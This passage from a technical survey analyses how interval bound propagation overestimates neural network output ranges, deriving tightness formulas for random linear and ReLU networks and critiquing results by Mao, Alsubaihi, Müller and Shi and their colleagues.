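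Such growth can make bounds useless within a few steps. Neumaier starts this system very close to a fixed point, a state that the system maps to itself, with an uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁵ in one coordinate. After 35 steps, every reachable state is still within 0.002 of the fixed point, but the interval radius passes 1 at step 16.

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, encountered the same growth with nonlinear systems. They used interval arithmetic to prove that some simulated controllers can remain stuck in bad behaviour, which required applying the same update function hundreds of times. One 1,000-step solution needed at least 163 bits of precision, about three times that of double-precision numbers, to keep the intervals narrow enough.

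### Rotations in small steps

Turning a square in several steps can widen its box more than turning it all at once, as the previous section showed. Each turn by an angle α between 0° and 90° multiplies the box's width by cos α + sin α, which Neumaier notes is also the spectral radius of |W|.

After a full turn, every point is back where it started, so the widening of the box is also its overestimation factor. We can divide the full turn into any number of equal steps:

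| Steps | Angle per step | Widening per step | Overestimation after a full turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.414 | 16 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.225 | 130 |
| 360 | 1° | 1.017 | 480 |

The total widening factor rises toward a limit as the steps get smaller. For a small angle α in radians, cos α + sin α is close to 1 + α, so m steps of 2π/m each give a total close to (1 + 2π/m)^m. This approaches e^(2π), or about 535, as m grows.

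Interval analysts reach the same rate by studying differential equations directly. In *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, Nedialkov and Jackson treat wrapping as a question of numerical stability, which lets them use eigenvalues instead of the complicated geometric arguments of earlier work. In *Simultaneously Dissipative Operators and the Infinitesimal Moore Effect in Interval Spaces*, Gorban, Shokin and Verbitskii consider the limit of infinitely small steps and use a formula for how fast a box with equal sides can grow. For each row of the matrix in the differential equation, they add the diagonal entry to the absolute values of the other entries, and the largest sum is the growth rate. For a steady rotation of one radian per unit of time, the matrix has zeros on the diagonal and 1 and −1 elsewhere, so the rate is 1. The box grows like eᵗ, and its width is multiplied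 by e^(2π) in a full turn, which takes 2π units of time.

Gorban and colleagues also show that, with axis-aligned boxes, the expansion is absent at every step size only if each coordinate evolves independently of the others and differences within each coordinate never grow. Almost every system with more than one dimension fails this condition.

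## How large is it in a randomly initialised linear network?

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, usually independent and as likely to be negative as positive. Averages over all possible random draws are easier to calculate than one network's overestimation factor, because they depend only on the hidden layer widths and the weight distribution.

### Random signs

Two linear layers with d hidden neurons between them have d paths from any one input to any one output. If every weight is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the d path products are also independent random signs.

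IBP adds the absolute values of the d random signs and gets d. The network adds the signs themselves, which is like taking d steps of length 1 along a line, each to the left or right at random. When we average the squared final distance, the products of different steps average to zero, and each step's square contributes 1. The average squared distance is therefore d, and a typical distance is about √d.

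With 100 hidden neurons, IBP gives 100 for every input-output pair, while the network's true effect averages 8.0. Positive and negative paths mostly cancel, although their sum is exactly zero in only about 8% of cases. With d hidden neurons, the overestimation factor grows like √d. Weights of varying size change only the constant in front of √d.

### Two layers of Gaussian weights

In Lemma 3.7, Mao and colleagues calculate the constant for weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The weights have standard deviation σ₁ in the first layer and σ₂ in the second, and input j has radius rⱼ.

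For the layer-wise box, we need the average absolute value of a Gaussian weight, which is √(2/π), or about 0.798, times its standard deviation. The two weights on a path are independent, so the absolute value of their product averages (2/π)σ₁σ₂. Adding up d paths, input j contributes on average

(2/π) · d · σ₁σ₂ · rⱼ

to the layer-wise radius of each output.

For the optimal box, we need the average absolute value of the signed sum a₁b₁ + … + a_d b_d, where the a's are the first-layer weights and the b's are the second-layer weights. With the b's fixed, this is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian with standard deviation σ₁√(b₁² + … + b_d²). Its average absolute value is √(2/π) times its standard deviation.

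It remains to average over the b's. The square root is the Euclidean length of a vector of d Gaussian numbers. If their standard deviation is 1, the average length is

m(d) = √2 · Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2).

The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to fractions: Γ(n) is (n−1)! for whole numbers n, and Γ(1/2) is √π. For d = 100, m(d) is 9.975, close to √100. Input j therefore contributes on average

√(2/π) · m(d) · σ₁σ₂ · rⱼ

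to the optimal radius. Dividing this by the layer-wise contribution gives the tightness:

τ(d) = √π · Γ((d+1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d)) ≈ 1.25/√d.

A single hidden neuron leaves only one path from each input to each output, so nothing can cancel, and the formula correctly gives τ(1) = 1. For two hidden neurons, it gives τ(2) = π/4. The approximation is too high by 1.6% at d = 16 and by 0.25% at d = 100.

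| Hidden width d | Tightness τ(d) | Overestimation factor 1/τ(d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.785 | 1.27 |
| 16 | 0.308 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 8.0 |
| 500 | 0.056 | 17.9 |
| 4,096 | 0.020 | 51.1 |

Mao and colleagues use the value for 500 neurons to illustrate the last hidden layer of CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network common in certified training. They also prove that 1/τ(d) increases with d, so every hidden layer with at least two neurons gives a factor of at least 4/π, or about 1.27. The random orthogonal layers of the previous section behave almost identically, because the average absolute row sum of a random d × d orthogonal matrix is exactly 1/τ(d).

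### Input size and weight variance

τ(d) does not depend on the number of inputs, although a network with more inputs has wider boxes. Each input contributes its own radius times a constant, and for every input, the constant for the layer-wise box is 1/τ(d) times the constant for the optimal box. The ratio is therefore the same with 10 inputs or 3,072, even if the inputs have different radii.

The standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ multiply both radii, so they cancel too. As Mao and colleagues point out, rescaling the initial weights therefore cannot improve tightness.

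The same argument applies to the logit differences that a verifier bounds. If the verifier subtracts the weight rows of two classes before bounding, the resulting row has independent Gaussian weights with twice the variance. Tightness does not depend on this variance, so it is again τ(d) for the difference.

### A ratio of averages

τ(d) is the average optimal radius divided by the average layer-wise radius. It isn't the average tightness of individual networks, and 1/τ(d) isn't their average overestimation factor. Mao and colleagues call it the expected tightness in their lemma, but they specify in a revised version of the paper, available in November 2026, that it is a ratio of expected radii.

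The difference matters most when a single input varies. The true radius of an output is then the absolute value of one nearly Gaussian number, which is often close to zero, while the layer-wise radius hardly changes from one network to the next. With 100 hidden neurons, the ratio of averages is 0.125, but about 6% of random networks have a tightness below 0.0125, so their bounds are more than 80 times too wide. The overestimation factor averaged over all networks is infinite, because true radii near zero, which make the factor arbitrarily large, are too common.

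With many inputs, the differences average out. For a given output, let b be its row of second-layer weights. As the number of inputs grows, the tightness of that output approaches

√(b₁² + … + b_d²) / (|b₁| + … + |b_d|),

which is the Euclidean length of the row divided by the sum of its absolute values. With 100 hidden neurons, this varies by only about 3% between outputs. A single random two-layer network that takes CIFAR-10 images will thus have a tightness close to 0.125 for nearly all its outputs. The spread grows with depth. For five layers of width 100 it is about 12%, still small compared with an overestimation factor in the thousands.

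### A bound for more layers

For a network of L layers, Corollary 3.8 of Mao and colleagues gives

τ ≤ τ(d_min)^⌊L/2⌋,

where d_min is the width of the narrowest hidden layer and ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. Since this is an upper limit on tightness, it is a lower limit on the overestimation factor.

The proof groups the layers in pairs. Within a pair, by Lemma 3.7, every entry of |W₂W₁| is on average τ(d₁) times the same entry of |W₂||W₁|, where d₁ is the width of the hidden layer between the two. Taking absolute values of each merged pair and multiplying the results produces a matrix at least as large as the one that gives the optimal radius, because merging all the layers can only allow more cancellation. The pairs are independent, so their averages multiply, and each pair contributes one factor of τ. If L is odd, the leftover layer contributes no factor. The last step replaces every hidden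 width with the smallest one, which can only raise the limit, since τ falls as the width grows.

The proof therefore accounts for cancellation within each pair but not between consecutive pairs. In a five-layer network, it accounts for cancellation at two of the four hidden layers.

### The exact value for any depth

For Gaussian weights, we can calculate the ratio exactly rather than just bound it, by following one input through the network and applying the two-layer argument at each step.

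Let layer k have weights with standard deviation σₖ, and let d₁, …, d_{L−1} be the widths of the hidden layers. The effect of input j on the first hidden layer is column j of W₁, a vector of d₁ independent Gaussian numbers. Its average length is σ₁m(d₁).

The second layer multiplies this vector by W₂. If we hold the vector fixed, each entry of the result is a sum of independent Gaussian weights multiplied by fixed numbers. The entries are therefore independent Gaussians, each with standard deviation σ₂ times the length of the old vector, and the average length of the result is σ₂m(d₂) times the old length. This factor doesn't depend on the old vector's direction, so the same step applies to the next layer, and the factors multiply.

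After the last hidden layer, the average length is σ₁m(d₁) · σ₂m(d₂) ⋯ σ_{L−1}m(d_{L−1}). The output layer combines the vector into a single Gaussian number per output, and taking its average absolute value adds a factor of √(2/π)σ_L. The average contribution of input j to the optimal radius is therefore

√(2/π) · σ₁⋯σ_L · m(d₁)⋯m(d_{L−1}) · rⱼ.

The layer-wise contribution is simpler. There are d₁ · d₂ ⋯ d_{L−1} paths from the input to the output, each with L independent weights, so the average is

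(2/π)^(L/2) · σ₁⋯σ_L · d₁⋯d_{L−1} · rⱼ.

When we divide, the standard deviations and the input radius cancel again. What remains is one factor m(dₖ)/(√(2/π)dₖ) for each hidden layer, and this factor is τ(dₖ). The ratio of average radii is therefore exactly

τ = τ(d₁) · τ(d₂) ⋯ τ(d_{L−1}).

Each of the L − 1 hidden layers loosens the bounds by its own factor, and the order of the layers does not matter. For five layers with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, τ is 0.125⁴, or about 0.00024, so the layer-wise box is on average about 4,100 times wider than the optimal one. The corollary guarantees only a factor of 64.

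| Layers | Factor guaranteed by Corollary 3.8 | Exact factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 64 |
| 4 | 64 | 510 |
| 5 | 64 | 4,100 |
| 10 | 33,000 | 130 million |

(All hidden layers have 100 neurons.)

In a deep network of constant width, the corollary's exponent is about half the correct one. The gap can be larger when the widths differ. In a four-layer network with hidden widths of 500, 10 and 500, the exact factor is 17.9 × 2.6 × 17.9, or about 820. The corollary gives only 6.7 because it uses the smallest width, 10, for every hidden layer. Stopping before the last step of its proof gives a better guarantee of about 320, because the two hidden layers included in the pairing are the wide ones.

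Doubling the width of every hidden layer in the five-layer network multiplies the factor by about √2 four times, which raises it from 4,100 to about 16,000. Adding a sixth layer instead, with the width still at 100, raises it to about 33,000. The factor grows as a power of the width at fixed depth and exponentially with depth at fixed width. Mao and colleagues observed both patterns when they varied the width and depth of a randomly initialised CNN7 on CIFAR-10, including a version without activation functions. Their lemma assumes fully connected layers, so the experiment suggests the patterns do not depend on that assumption.

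The factor still grows when layers are narrow, but more slowly. With two neurons in every hidden layer, it grows 1.27-fold per hidden layer and reaches about 98 after 20 layers. The repeated matrix H of the previous section, also with two neurons per layer, reached 1,024 at the same depth because the signs in H make its paths cancel far more than random signs do.

### Other distributions of weights

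PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, by default draws the weights of a linear layer from a uniform distribution centred on zero, not a Gaussian. This changes the constant but not the √d.

What matters is how large a typical weight is compared with the standard deviation. Let ρ be the average absolute weight divided by the standard deviation. The layer-wise radius adds up absolute values, so each path contributes ρ²σ₁σ₂ on average. The true effect is a sum of many independent terms with a combined standard deviation of √d · σ₁σ₂. By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to Gaussian when d is large, whatever the distribution of the individual weights, so its average absolute value is about 0.798√d · σ₁σ₂. The tightness of two layers is therefore about

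0.798 / (ρ²√d).

| Weights | ρ | Tightness of two layers | Factor for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.798 | 1.25/√d | 8.0 |
| Uniform | 0.866 | 1.06/√d | 9.4 |
| Random signs, all of equal size | 1 | 0.80/√d | 12.6 |

The standard deviation gives more influence to large weights than the average absolute value does, so ρ is never greater than 1, and it equals 1 only when all weights have the same absolute value. Equal-sized weights are therefore the worst case, as they were for orthogonal layers. Gaussian weights do a little better than uniform ones because more of their variance comes from a few large weights, and the many small ones widen the IBP bounds less.

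In a deeper network, every layer contributes its own ρ to the layer-wise radius. For wide layers, the tightness is about

0.798 / (ρ^L · √(d₁ ⋯ d_{L−1})),

if all layers use the same distribution. For five layers of width 100, the overestimation factor is a little over 6,000 with uniform weights and about 12,500 with random signs, compared with 4,100 for Gaussian weights.

These results require weights that average zero. If 60% of the ±1 weights in both layers are positive, a path's product averages 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the true sum over d paths averages 0.04d, with random variation of about √d. With 100 hidden neurons, the average is 4 and the random variation is about 10, so little changes. With a million, the average is 40,000 and the random variation is about 1,000. As d grows, the tightness levels off near 0.04 instead of continuing to fall.

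### The revised proofs

The revised paper corrects the second version's approximation of the overestimation factor for wide layers from √(d/π) to √(2d/π), which agrees with the exact formula. For 500 hidden neurons, the old approximation gives 12.6 and the new one 17.8, against an exact value of 17.9. The formula in Lemma 3.7 and the values in the first table are unchanged.

The second version gave only a short sketch of the corollary's proof. The revised version gives the pairing argument in full and states the corollary's conditions, which include at least two layers and independent Gaussian weights with mean zero. The result is unchanged.

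The revised paper reports a formalisation of its results in Lean, the proof assistant that George and colleagues used for the core of IBP. It cites Paper Formalizer, a 2026 tool by Mao, Sun, Zhang and Vechev. Other researchers built the similarly named *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which also helps authors turn their papers into Lean proofs.

### Using the gap to get narrower intervals

Alsubaihi, Bibi and colleagues (2019), in *Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Deep Neural Network Training*, tried to take advantage of this cancellation. They studied two affine layers with k ReLU neurons between them. Let aⱼ be the column of first-layer weights from input j to those neurons. If the second-layer weights are Gaussian, the magnitude of the signed sum over paths is on average proportional to the Euclidean length of aⱼ, while IBP's sum is on average proportional to the sum of the absolute values of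 its entries. If the first-layer weights are Gaussian too, the length grows like √k and the sum of absolute values like k.

To keep the cancellation, they replace each neuron's ReLU with a fixed switch, which is off if the neuron's upper bound is negative and on otherwise. This makes the whole block linear, so they can multiply its two weight matrices before taking absolute values, as for the optimal box of a linear network. For deeper networks, they repeat the procedure block by block.

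In random fully connected networks with 500 neurons per layer, the resulting intervals were more than a million times narrower than IBP's at ten layers. On a small network that classifies handwritten digits with about 99% accuracy, they were 15 to 17 times narrower.

Part of this gain comes from excluding values that the network can produce. A neuron whose input ranges from negative to positive is off for some inputs in the box, but the method treats it as on for all of them. For example, suppose a network has a single input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons that receive x and −x, and an output that adds their ReLU values. The output is |x|, which ranges from 0 to 1. Both neurons have an upper bound of 1, so the method treats both as on, and the linear replacement computes x − x = 0. The method returns the interval [0, 0], although x = 1 gives an output of 1. IBP returns [0, 2], which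 is too wide but contains every output.

Alsubaihi and colleagues claim only that the intervals are valid in expectation, meaning that when the network has many inputs, the average upper bound over random weights is at least as high as the average true maximum, and the average lower bound is at least as low as the average true minimum. This cannot certify any particular network. The proof also has a weak step. It assumes that the true maximum lies within some number of standard deviations of the output at a random point in the box, and keeps that number fixed as the number of inputs n grows. But in a linear network with random weights, the true radius grows in proportion to n while the standard deviation grows only like √n, so the number of standard deviations must grow too, and the comparison in the proof no longer establishes the theorem.

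In their experiments with random networks, they estimated the true range from a million random points in the box plus all of its corners. The computed interval missed much of the true range when there were only two inputs, but it nearly always contained the whole range with 15 or 20. For the digit classifier, they used an exact solver to find the true range for 100 images. The computed intervals contained all of it at ε = 0.01 and 0.02, but at ε = 0.03 they covered 97% of it on average and only 63.5% in the worst case. A proof based on these intervals would therefore be unsound at ε = 0.03, which is a tenth of the perturbation size that Gowal and colleagues used for their verified error rates on digits.

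The theorem that these intervals are narrower than IBP's requires the Euclidean length of aⱼ to be small enough compared with its total. For Gaussian weights, Alsubaihi and colleagues calculate √k minus a multiple of k, where k is the number of hidden neurons. They print the multiple as 0.798, but their definition gives 1/π, or 0.318. The difference still becomes more negative as k grows, but with the corrected constant it is negative from 10 hidden neurons on, instead of from 2.

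When the weights are not random, the method can also be far worse than IBP. Alsubaihi and colleagues give a failure case in which each input in [−1, 1] feeds one hidden neuron, with a weight of 1,000 and a bias of −999, and the output weights are all −10. Only one path connects each input to the output, so no cancellation is possible, and IBP gives the exact range of [−10, 0] per neuron. The hidden neurons are off for almost all inputs, but their upper bound is 1, so the method treats them as on and returns [−10, 19,990].

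Alsubaihi and colleagues plot histograms of trained weights, find them roughly Gaussian, and argue that trained networks are therefore close enough to the random case. But the √k depends on the signs in one layer being independent of the signs in the next, and a histogram shows only how large the weights are and how many are negative. For example, both layers could have Gaussian histograms even if every second-layer weight of an output equalled the first-layer weight on the same path. Every path product would then be a square, so none would cancel and IBP would be exact.

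## Do the results for linear networks carry over to ReLU networks?

The formulas for random networks in the previous section apply to weight matrices with no activation functions between them. Adding a ReLU after each hidden layer changes both the IBP box and the true range of the outputs. For very small input boxes, the linear results carry over with a modest correction. For larger boxes, the ReLU causes overestimation that the linear model does not account for.

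### The ReLU halves the average width

The effect of a ReLU on an interval with centre c and radius r depends on where the interval lies.

| Position of the interval | State of the neuron | Radius after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above zero | Active | r |
| Entirely below zero | Inactive | 0 |
| Zero lies inside it | Unstable | (c + r)/2 |

A ReLU never widens an interval, because it never moves two values further apart. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) uses the same property in its proofs.

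Shi and colleagues calculate the average effect at random initialisation by integrating over all possible centres. Pairing each interval of centre c and radius r with its mirror image, which has centre −c and the same radius, gives the same answer more quickly. If one of the two is active, the other is inactive, and their radii after the ReLU are r and 0. If both are unstable, the radii are (r + c)/2 and (r − c)/2. Either way they add up to r, so the average is r/2.

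With random weights, a neuron's interval and its mirror image around zero are equally likely, because reversing the sign of every weight in the neuron's row flips the sign of the interval's centre and doesn't change its radius. This holds at every layer and for boxes of any size, provided the biases are zero or symmetrically distributed around zero.

The ReLU's factor of one half offsets little of the growth in the affine layers. Suppose each neuron has n inputs and Gaussian weights with variance 2/n, a common choice because it keeps the typical size of a ReLU network's values constant across layers. An affine layer then multiplies the average width by about 1.13√n, and the ReLU reduces this factor to √(n/π). For 100 inputs, the factors are 11.3 and 5.6. The combined factor, which Shi and colleagues call the difference gain, is above 1 for any neuron with at least four inputs. When they propagated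 boxes through a simple untrained convolutional network, the widths exploded with depth.

### Very small boxes

A ReLU can narrow the IBP box without making it tighter, because it also shrinks the true range. The comparison is simplest when the input box is so small that every neuron's interval stays on one side of zero. Throughout the box, active neurons then pass their values on and inactive ones output zero, so the network is linear there. Its weight matrices are the original ones with the rows of the inactive neurons set to zero.

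Mao and colleagues define the local tightness of a ReLU network at an input x this way. Let Dₖ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron of hidden layer k that is active at x and a 0 for every other neuron. When all inputs have the same radius, the local tightness of each output is the corresponding entry of

|W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁|**1** divided by that of |W_L| D_{L−1} |W_{L−1}| ⋯ D₁ |W₁|**1**,

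where **1** is a vector of ones. The two expressions are the rates at which the optimal and layer-wise radii grow as ε rises from zero. The definition excludes inputs at which some neuron is exactly at the point of switching.

Local tightness can differ between inputs to the same network. Suppose the earlier two-layer example, in which both weight matrices have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), has a ReLU after the first layer. At the input (0.5, 0.2), the hidden values before the ReLU are 0.7 and 0.3, so both neurons are active and the tightness is 0.5, as in the linear network. At (0.2, 0.5), they are 0.7 and −0.3, so the second neuron is inactive. Only one path then leads from each input to each output, so nothing can cancel and the tightness is 1. Both values hold for boxes with a radius below 0.15. At larger radii, the second neuron's interval includes zero.

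### Half the neurons, √2 times the tightness

In a random network, the ReLU removes about half of the hidden neurons at any given input. Mao and colleagues calculate the effect in Corollary A.2 for a two-layer network with independent Gaussian weights and no biases. Each hidden neuron is active with probability one half, regardless of the absolute values of its weights, again because reversing the signs of a row of weights switches the neuron's state.

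IBP adds up the magnitudes of the paths, so losing half of the paths halves the average layer-wise radius. The true effect of an input is a signed sum over the K remaining paths, and its typical size is proportional to √K. Since K is about n/2, the optimal radius falls only by a factor of about √2. Tightness therefore rises by a factor of √2 in wide networks.

For any width, the exact factor is

2 · E[m(K)] / m(n),

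where m is the average length of a Gaussian vector from the previous section, with m(0) = 0, and E averages over the number K of active neurons. K follows the same distribution as the number of heads in n coin tosses.

| Hidden width n | Overestimation, linear | Overestimation, ReLU | Gain in tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 1.41 |
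| 500 | 17.9 | 12.6 | 1.41 |

A ReLU layer with n neurons is thus about as tight as a linear layer with n/2.

Mao and colleagues also estimated the gain by sampling random networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They obtained 1.4167 ± 0.0059 for a fully connected network and 1.4228 ± 0.0368 for a convolutional one, compared with a theoretical value of 1.4142. The convolutional network does not meet the corollary's assumptions because its weights repeat.

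The corollary covers two layers, but the argument works at every hidden layer. With the previous layer's values held fixed, the squared effect of an input on a neuron is independent of whether that neuron is active. Each hidden layer therefore multiplies the overestimation by its own factor, as in the linear case. For five layers with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, the total factor is about 1,040, compared with 4,100 for the linear network. In wide networks, the factor per hidden layer is √(n/π) instead of √(2n/π), so the overestimation still grows exponentially with depth.

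Rescaling the weights also leaves tightness unchanged in ReLU networks without biases, for boxes of any size. Doubling all the weights of a layer doubles every later value, true or computed, and leaves each neuron in the same state.

The untrained CNN7 of the previous section loses tightness both with and without ReLUs. On the conference poster by Mao and colleagues, the plot scale is marked from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² for widths from 16 to 1,024, and from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁸ for depths from 3 to 13 layers. The formula for linear networks fits the width range well. It predicts that making all six hidden layers 64 times wider reduces tightness by a factor of 8⁶, or about 260,000, which is between five and six powers of ten. The correction for ReLUs over six hidden layers is a factor of 8, less than one power of ten.

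### Growth rates in trained networks

Müller and colleagues measure how much each layer grows a box by dividing the layer's average output radius by its input radius, for an input box with the same radius in every dimension. For an affine layer, this growth rate is the sum of absolute weights in each row, averaged over the rows. They report rates between 10 and 100 for most linear and convolutional layers. For a ReLU layer, the rate cannot exceed 1.

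These figures come from three CNN7 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. Adversarial training uses inputs found by an attack and no interval bounds. IBP training uses interval bounds for the whole input box. SABR, which Müller and colleagues propose, uses interval bounds for a small box around an attacked input. The average row sums in the table include the effect of batch normalisation, a rescaling step after most layers.

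| Layer | Adversarial training | SABR | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Convolution 2 | 11.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| Convolution 4 | 20.9 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Convolution 5 | 22.5 | 5.6 | 31.8 |
| Fully connected 1 | 30.6 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Fully connected 2 | 40.1 | 34.3 | 97.2 |

Six of the seven layers in the adversarially trained network fall within the range of 10 to 100, but only four layers in the IBP-trained network and two in the SABR network do. Values for individual rows can be much larger than the average, up to 272.5 in the fifth convolution of the IBP-trained network.

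For the adversarially trained network, the seven averages multiply to about 350 million. If each of the six ReLU layers halved the radius, the box would still grow by a factor of about 5.5 million. This figure is rough because the rows within a layer differ and the ReLU layers may not halve the radius exactly.

### When the centres lean negative

The factor of one half depends on symmetry around zero, and training breaks that symmetry. On unperturbed test images, Müller and colleagues found that 37% of neurons were active in the adversarially trained network, 36% in the SABR network and 26% in the IBP-trained network.

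For a very small box, active neurons keep their radius and inactive neurons lose theirs, so the growth rate of a ReLU layer is the share of active neurons. For a very large box, every interval includes zero and the centre hardly matters, so the rate approaches one half. If fewer than half of the neurons are active in the small box, the rate must therefore rise at some point as the box grows.

Theorem 4.1 of Müller and colleagues describes this rise. Suppose that for every z > 0, a centre at −z is more likely than one at z. The average output radius then grows faster than linearly with the input radius δ. Increasing δ slightly widens the output of an active neuron at the full rate, that of an unstable neuron at half the rate, and that of an inactive neuron not at all. The slope is therefore

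P(c > δ) + ½ · P(−δ < c < δ).

As δ grows, inactive neurons with centres near −δ become unstable and add to the slope, while active neurons with centres near δ become unstable and reduce it. If more centres lie near −δ than near δ, the slope increases.

Müller and colleagues illustrate the theorem with normally distributed centres that have mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5. Working out the averages for that distribution gives:

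| Input radius | Average output radius | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0023 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.38 |

Doubling the input radius from 0.5 to 1 makes the output radius nearly five times as large. The growth rate stays below one half, so the ReLU shrinks these boxes more than it shrinks symmetric ones, but the difference gets smaller as the box grows.

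How much this matters depends on the network. In the IBP-trained network, only 1.2% of neurons are unstable over the whole input box, and the robust loss computed from interval bounds grows exponentially over a wide range of box sizes. In the adversarially trained network, 65.5% are unstable, and the loss grows only slightly faster than linearly. Müller and colleagues attribute this slower growth to the unstable neurons, especially those in later layers, which keep each layer's growth close to linear.

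### Larger boxes

An unstable neuron adds an error that the linear analysis does not include. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) explains that the true pairs of values before and after a ReLU lie on a bent line. IBP keeps only the endpoints of the two intervals, which allows every pair in a rectangle around that line. The bounds for later layers can then combine values that never occur together.

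The earlier network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows this effect in isolation. At any input other than zero, exactly one of its two neurons is active, so there is a single path and the local tightness is 1. But over [−1, 1] the IBP interval is twice as wide as the true range, because IBP allows both neurons to equal 1 at once. If the box has centre c and radius r and includes zero, the overestimation factor is 2r/(r + |c|). It falls from 2 at c = 0 to 1 at |c| = r, where one neuron is inactive over the whole box.

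To test how reliable local tightness is, Mao and colleagues compared it with exact values from mixed-integer programming, which represents whether each neuron is on or off as a 0-or-1 variable and finds the true range of the outputs. This method is slow, so they used a small three-layer convolutional network on MNIST, trained at ε = 0.05 with either IBP or adversarial training. The average relative error of local tightness was below 0.5% for boxes up to ε = 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1.

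In a second test, on CIFAR-10 with networks trained at ε = 0.005, the error stayed below 0.3% for the adversarially trained network. For the IBP-trained network, local tightness was consistently about 1.2% too high. Mao and colleagues describe the largest radius mentioned in this test, 0.01, as greater than 8/255, but it is about a third of 8/255. The test therefore doesn't show how accurate the approximation is at that common setting.

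The agreement on small trained networks does not necessarily extend to deep untrained ones, whose boxes quickly become large. In a network with layers of 100 neurons, weight variance 2/n, inputs of typical size 1 and ε = 8/255, the intervals after the first affine layer have a radius of about 0.35 and their centres have a standard deviation of 1.4, so about 20% of the neurons are unstable. After the second, the radius is about 2 and more than 80% are unstable. From the third layer on, nearly all of them are unstable, so local tightness no longer describes the network over the whole box.

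However, the overestimation factor grows exponentially with depth even when the box is large. By the halving argument, IBP multiplies the average width by √(n/π) at every layer for a box of any size, which is a factor of 5.6 with 100 neurons per layer. The true width grows more slowly, because a square matrix of random Gaussian weights with variance 2/n can increase the Euclidean distance between two points by a factor of at most about 2√2, or 2.8, and a ReLU cannot increase it at all. In the long run, the overestimation factor therefore at least roughly doubles with each layer of 100 neurons.

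## Can a smaller initial weight scale stop the growth?

Shi and colleagues choose the scale of a network's random initial weights so that the average width of the IBP boxes stays constant from layer to layer. This stops the boxes from growing in a plain ReLU network, but it doesn't change the overestimation factor, because smaller weights shrink the true range of the outputs just as much as the box.

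### The difference gain

Consider a ReLU followed by an affine layer in which every neuron has n inputs. At random initialisation, the halving by the ReLU and the |W| rule together multiply the average width by the difference gain,

(n/2) · E|W|,

where E|W| is the average absolute weight. The first layer of a network has no ReLU in front of it, so its factor is twice as large.

Common initialisation schemes make the typical weight proportional to 1/√n. This keeps the network's ordinary values at a steady size, because their terms partly cancel. Widths only add up, so a factor of √n remains in the gain. Shi and colleagues give formulas for most schemes and check them by averaging 100 random draws for layers of a CNN7:

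| Initial weights | Gain | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on ±1/√n | 0.25√n | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Normal, variance 1/n | 0.40√n | 9.57 | 13.54 | 72.2 |
| Random orthogonal | 0.40√n | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| He, normal, variance 2/n | 0.56√n | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| He, uniform on ±√(6/n) | 0.61√n | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |

The last column belongs to the network's large fully connected layer, which multiplies the average width by 45 or more in a single step.

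Shi and colleagues call the first scheme in the table Xavier initialisation, but its gain of ¼√n matches uniform weights between −1/√n and 1/√n, which is PyTorch's default for linear layers. For a layer with as many outputs as inputs, true Xavier initialisation has three times that variance and a gain of 0.43√n. For the uniform version of He initialisation, they print the formula (√3/4)√n, which gives 10.4 at n = 576, but their measured value of 14.70 fits the table's formula, (√6/4)√n. They give no formula for orthogonal weights, but their measurements agree with half of the √(2n/π) derived earlier for random orthogonal layers.

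With PyTorch's default and 512 inputs per neuron, the gain is 5.66. Six such layers multiply the average width by 5.66⁶, or 32,768. (That this equals the number of inputs in the table's last column is a coincidence.)

### Setting the gain to 1

For normally distributed weights with standard deviation σ, the average absolute weight is √(2/π) · σ. The gain is 1 when

(n/2) · √(2/π) · σ = 1, which gives σ = √(2π)/n.

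Shi and colleagues call this IBP initialisation. The standard deviation σ is now proportional to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so the difference from the default grows with layer size. With 512 inputs, σ is 0.0049, about a fifth of PyTorch's default. With 32,768 inputs, it is 0.000077, about 1/42 of the default. Shi and colleagues measured a gain between 1.00 and 1.01 at every layer size.

### The true range shrinks too

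The variance of the weights does not affect tightness at initialisation, and Mao and colleagues raise this as an objection to IBP initialisation in particular. In a wide ReLU network with n = 512 neurons per layer, each hidden layer still multiplies the overestimation factor for very small boxes by about √(n/π), or 12.8, under IBP initialisation. Because IBP initialisation keeps the average box width constant, the true width falls by that factor at each layer. After five hidden layers the boxes are about 340,000 times too wide, just as they would be with larger normal weights.

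The network's ordinary values shrink at the same rate. In a ReLU network, each layer multiplies the variance of a neuron's input by (n/2) times the variance of the weights, a rule from the analysis behind He initialisation. He initialisation sets this product to 1. With σ = √(2π)/n it is

(n/2) · (2π/n²) = π/n,

which is 0.006 for 512 inputs. The standard deviation of the signal therefore falls by a factor of √(n/π), again 12.8, at every layer.

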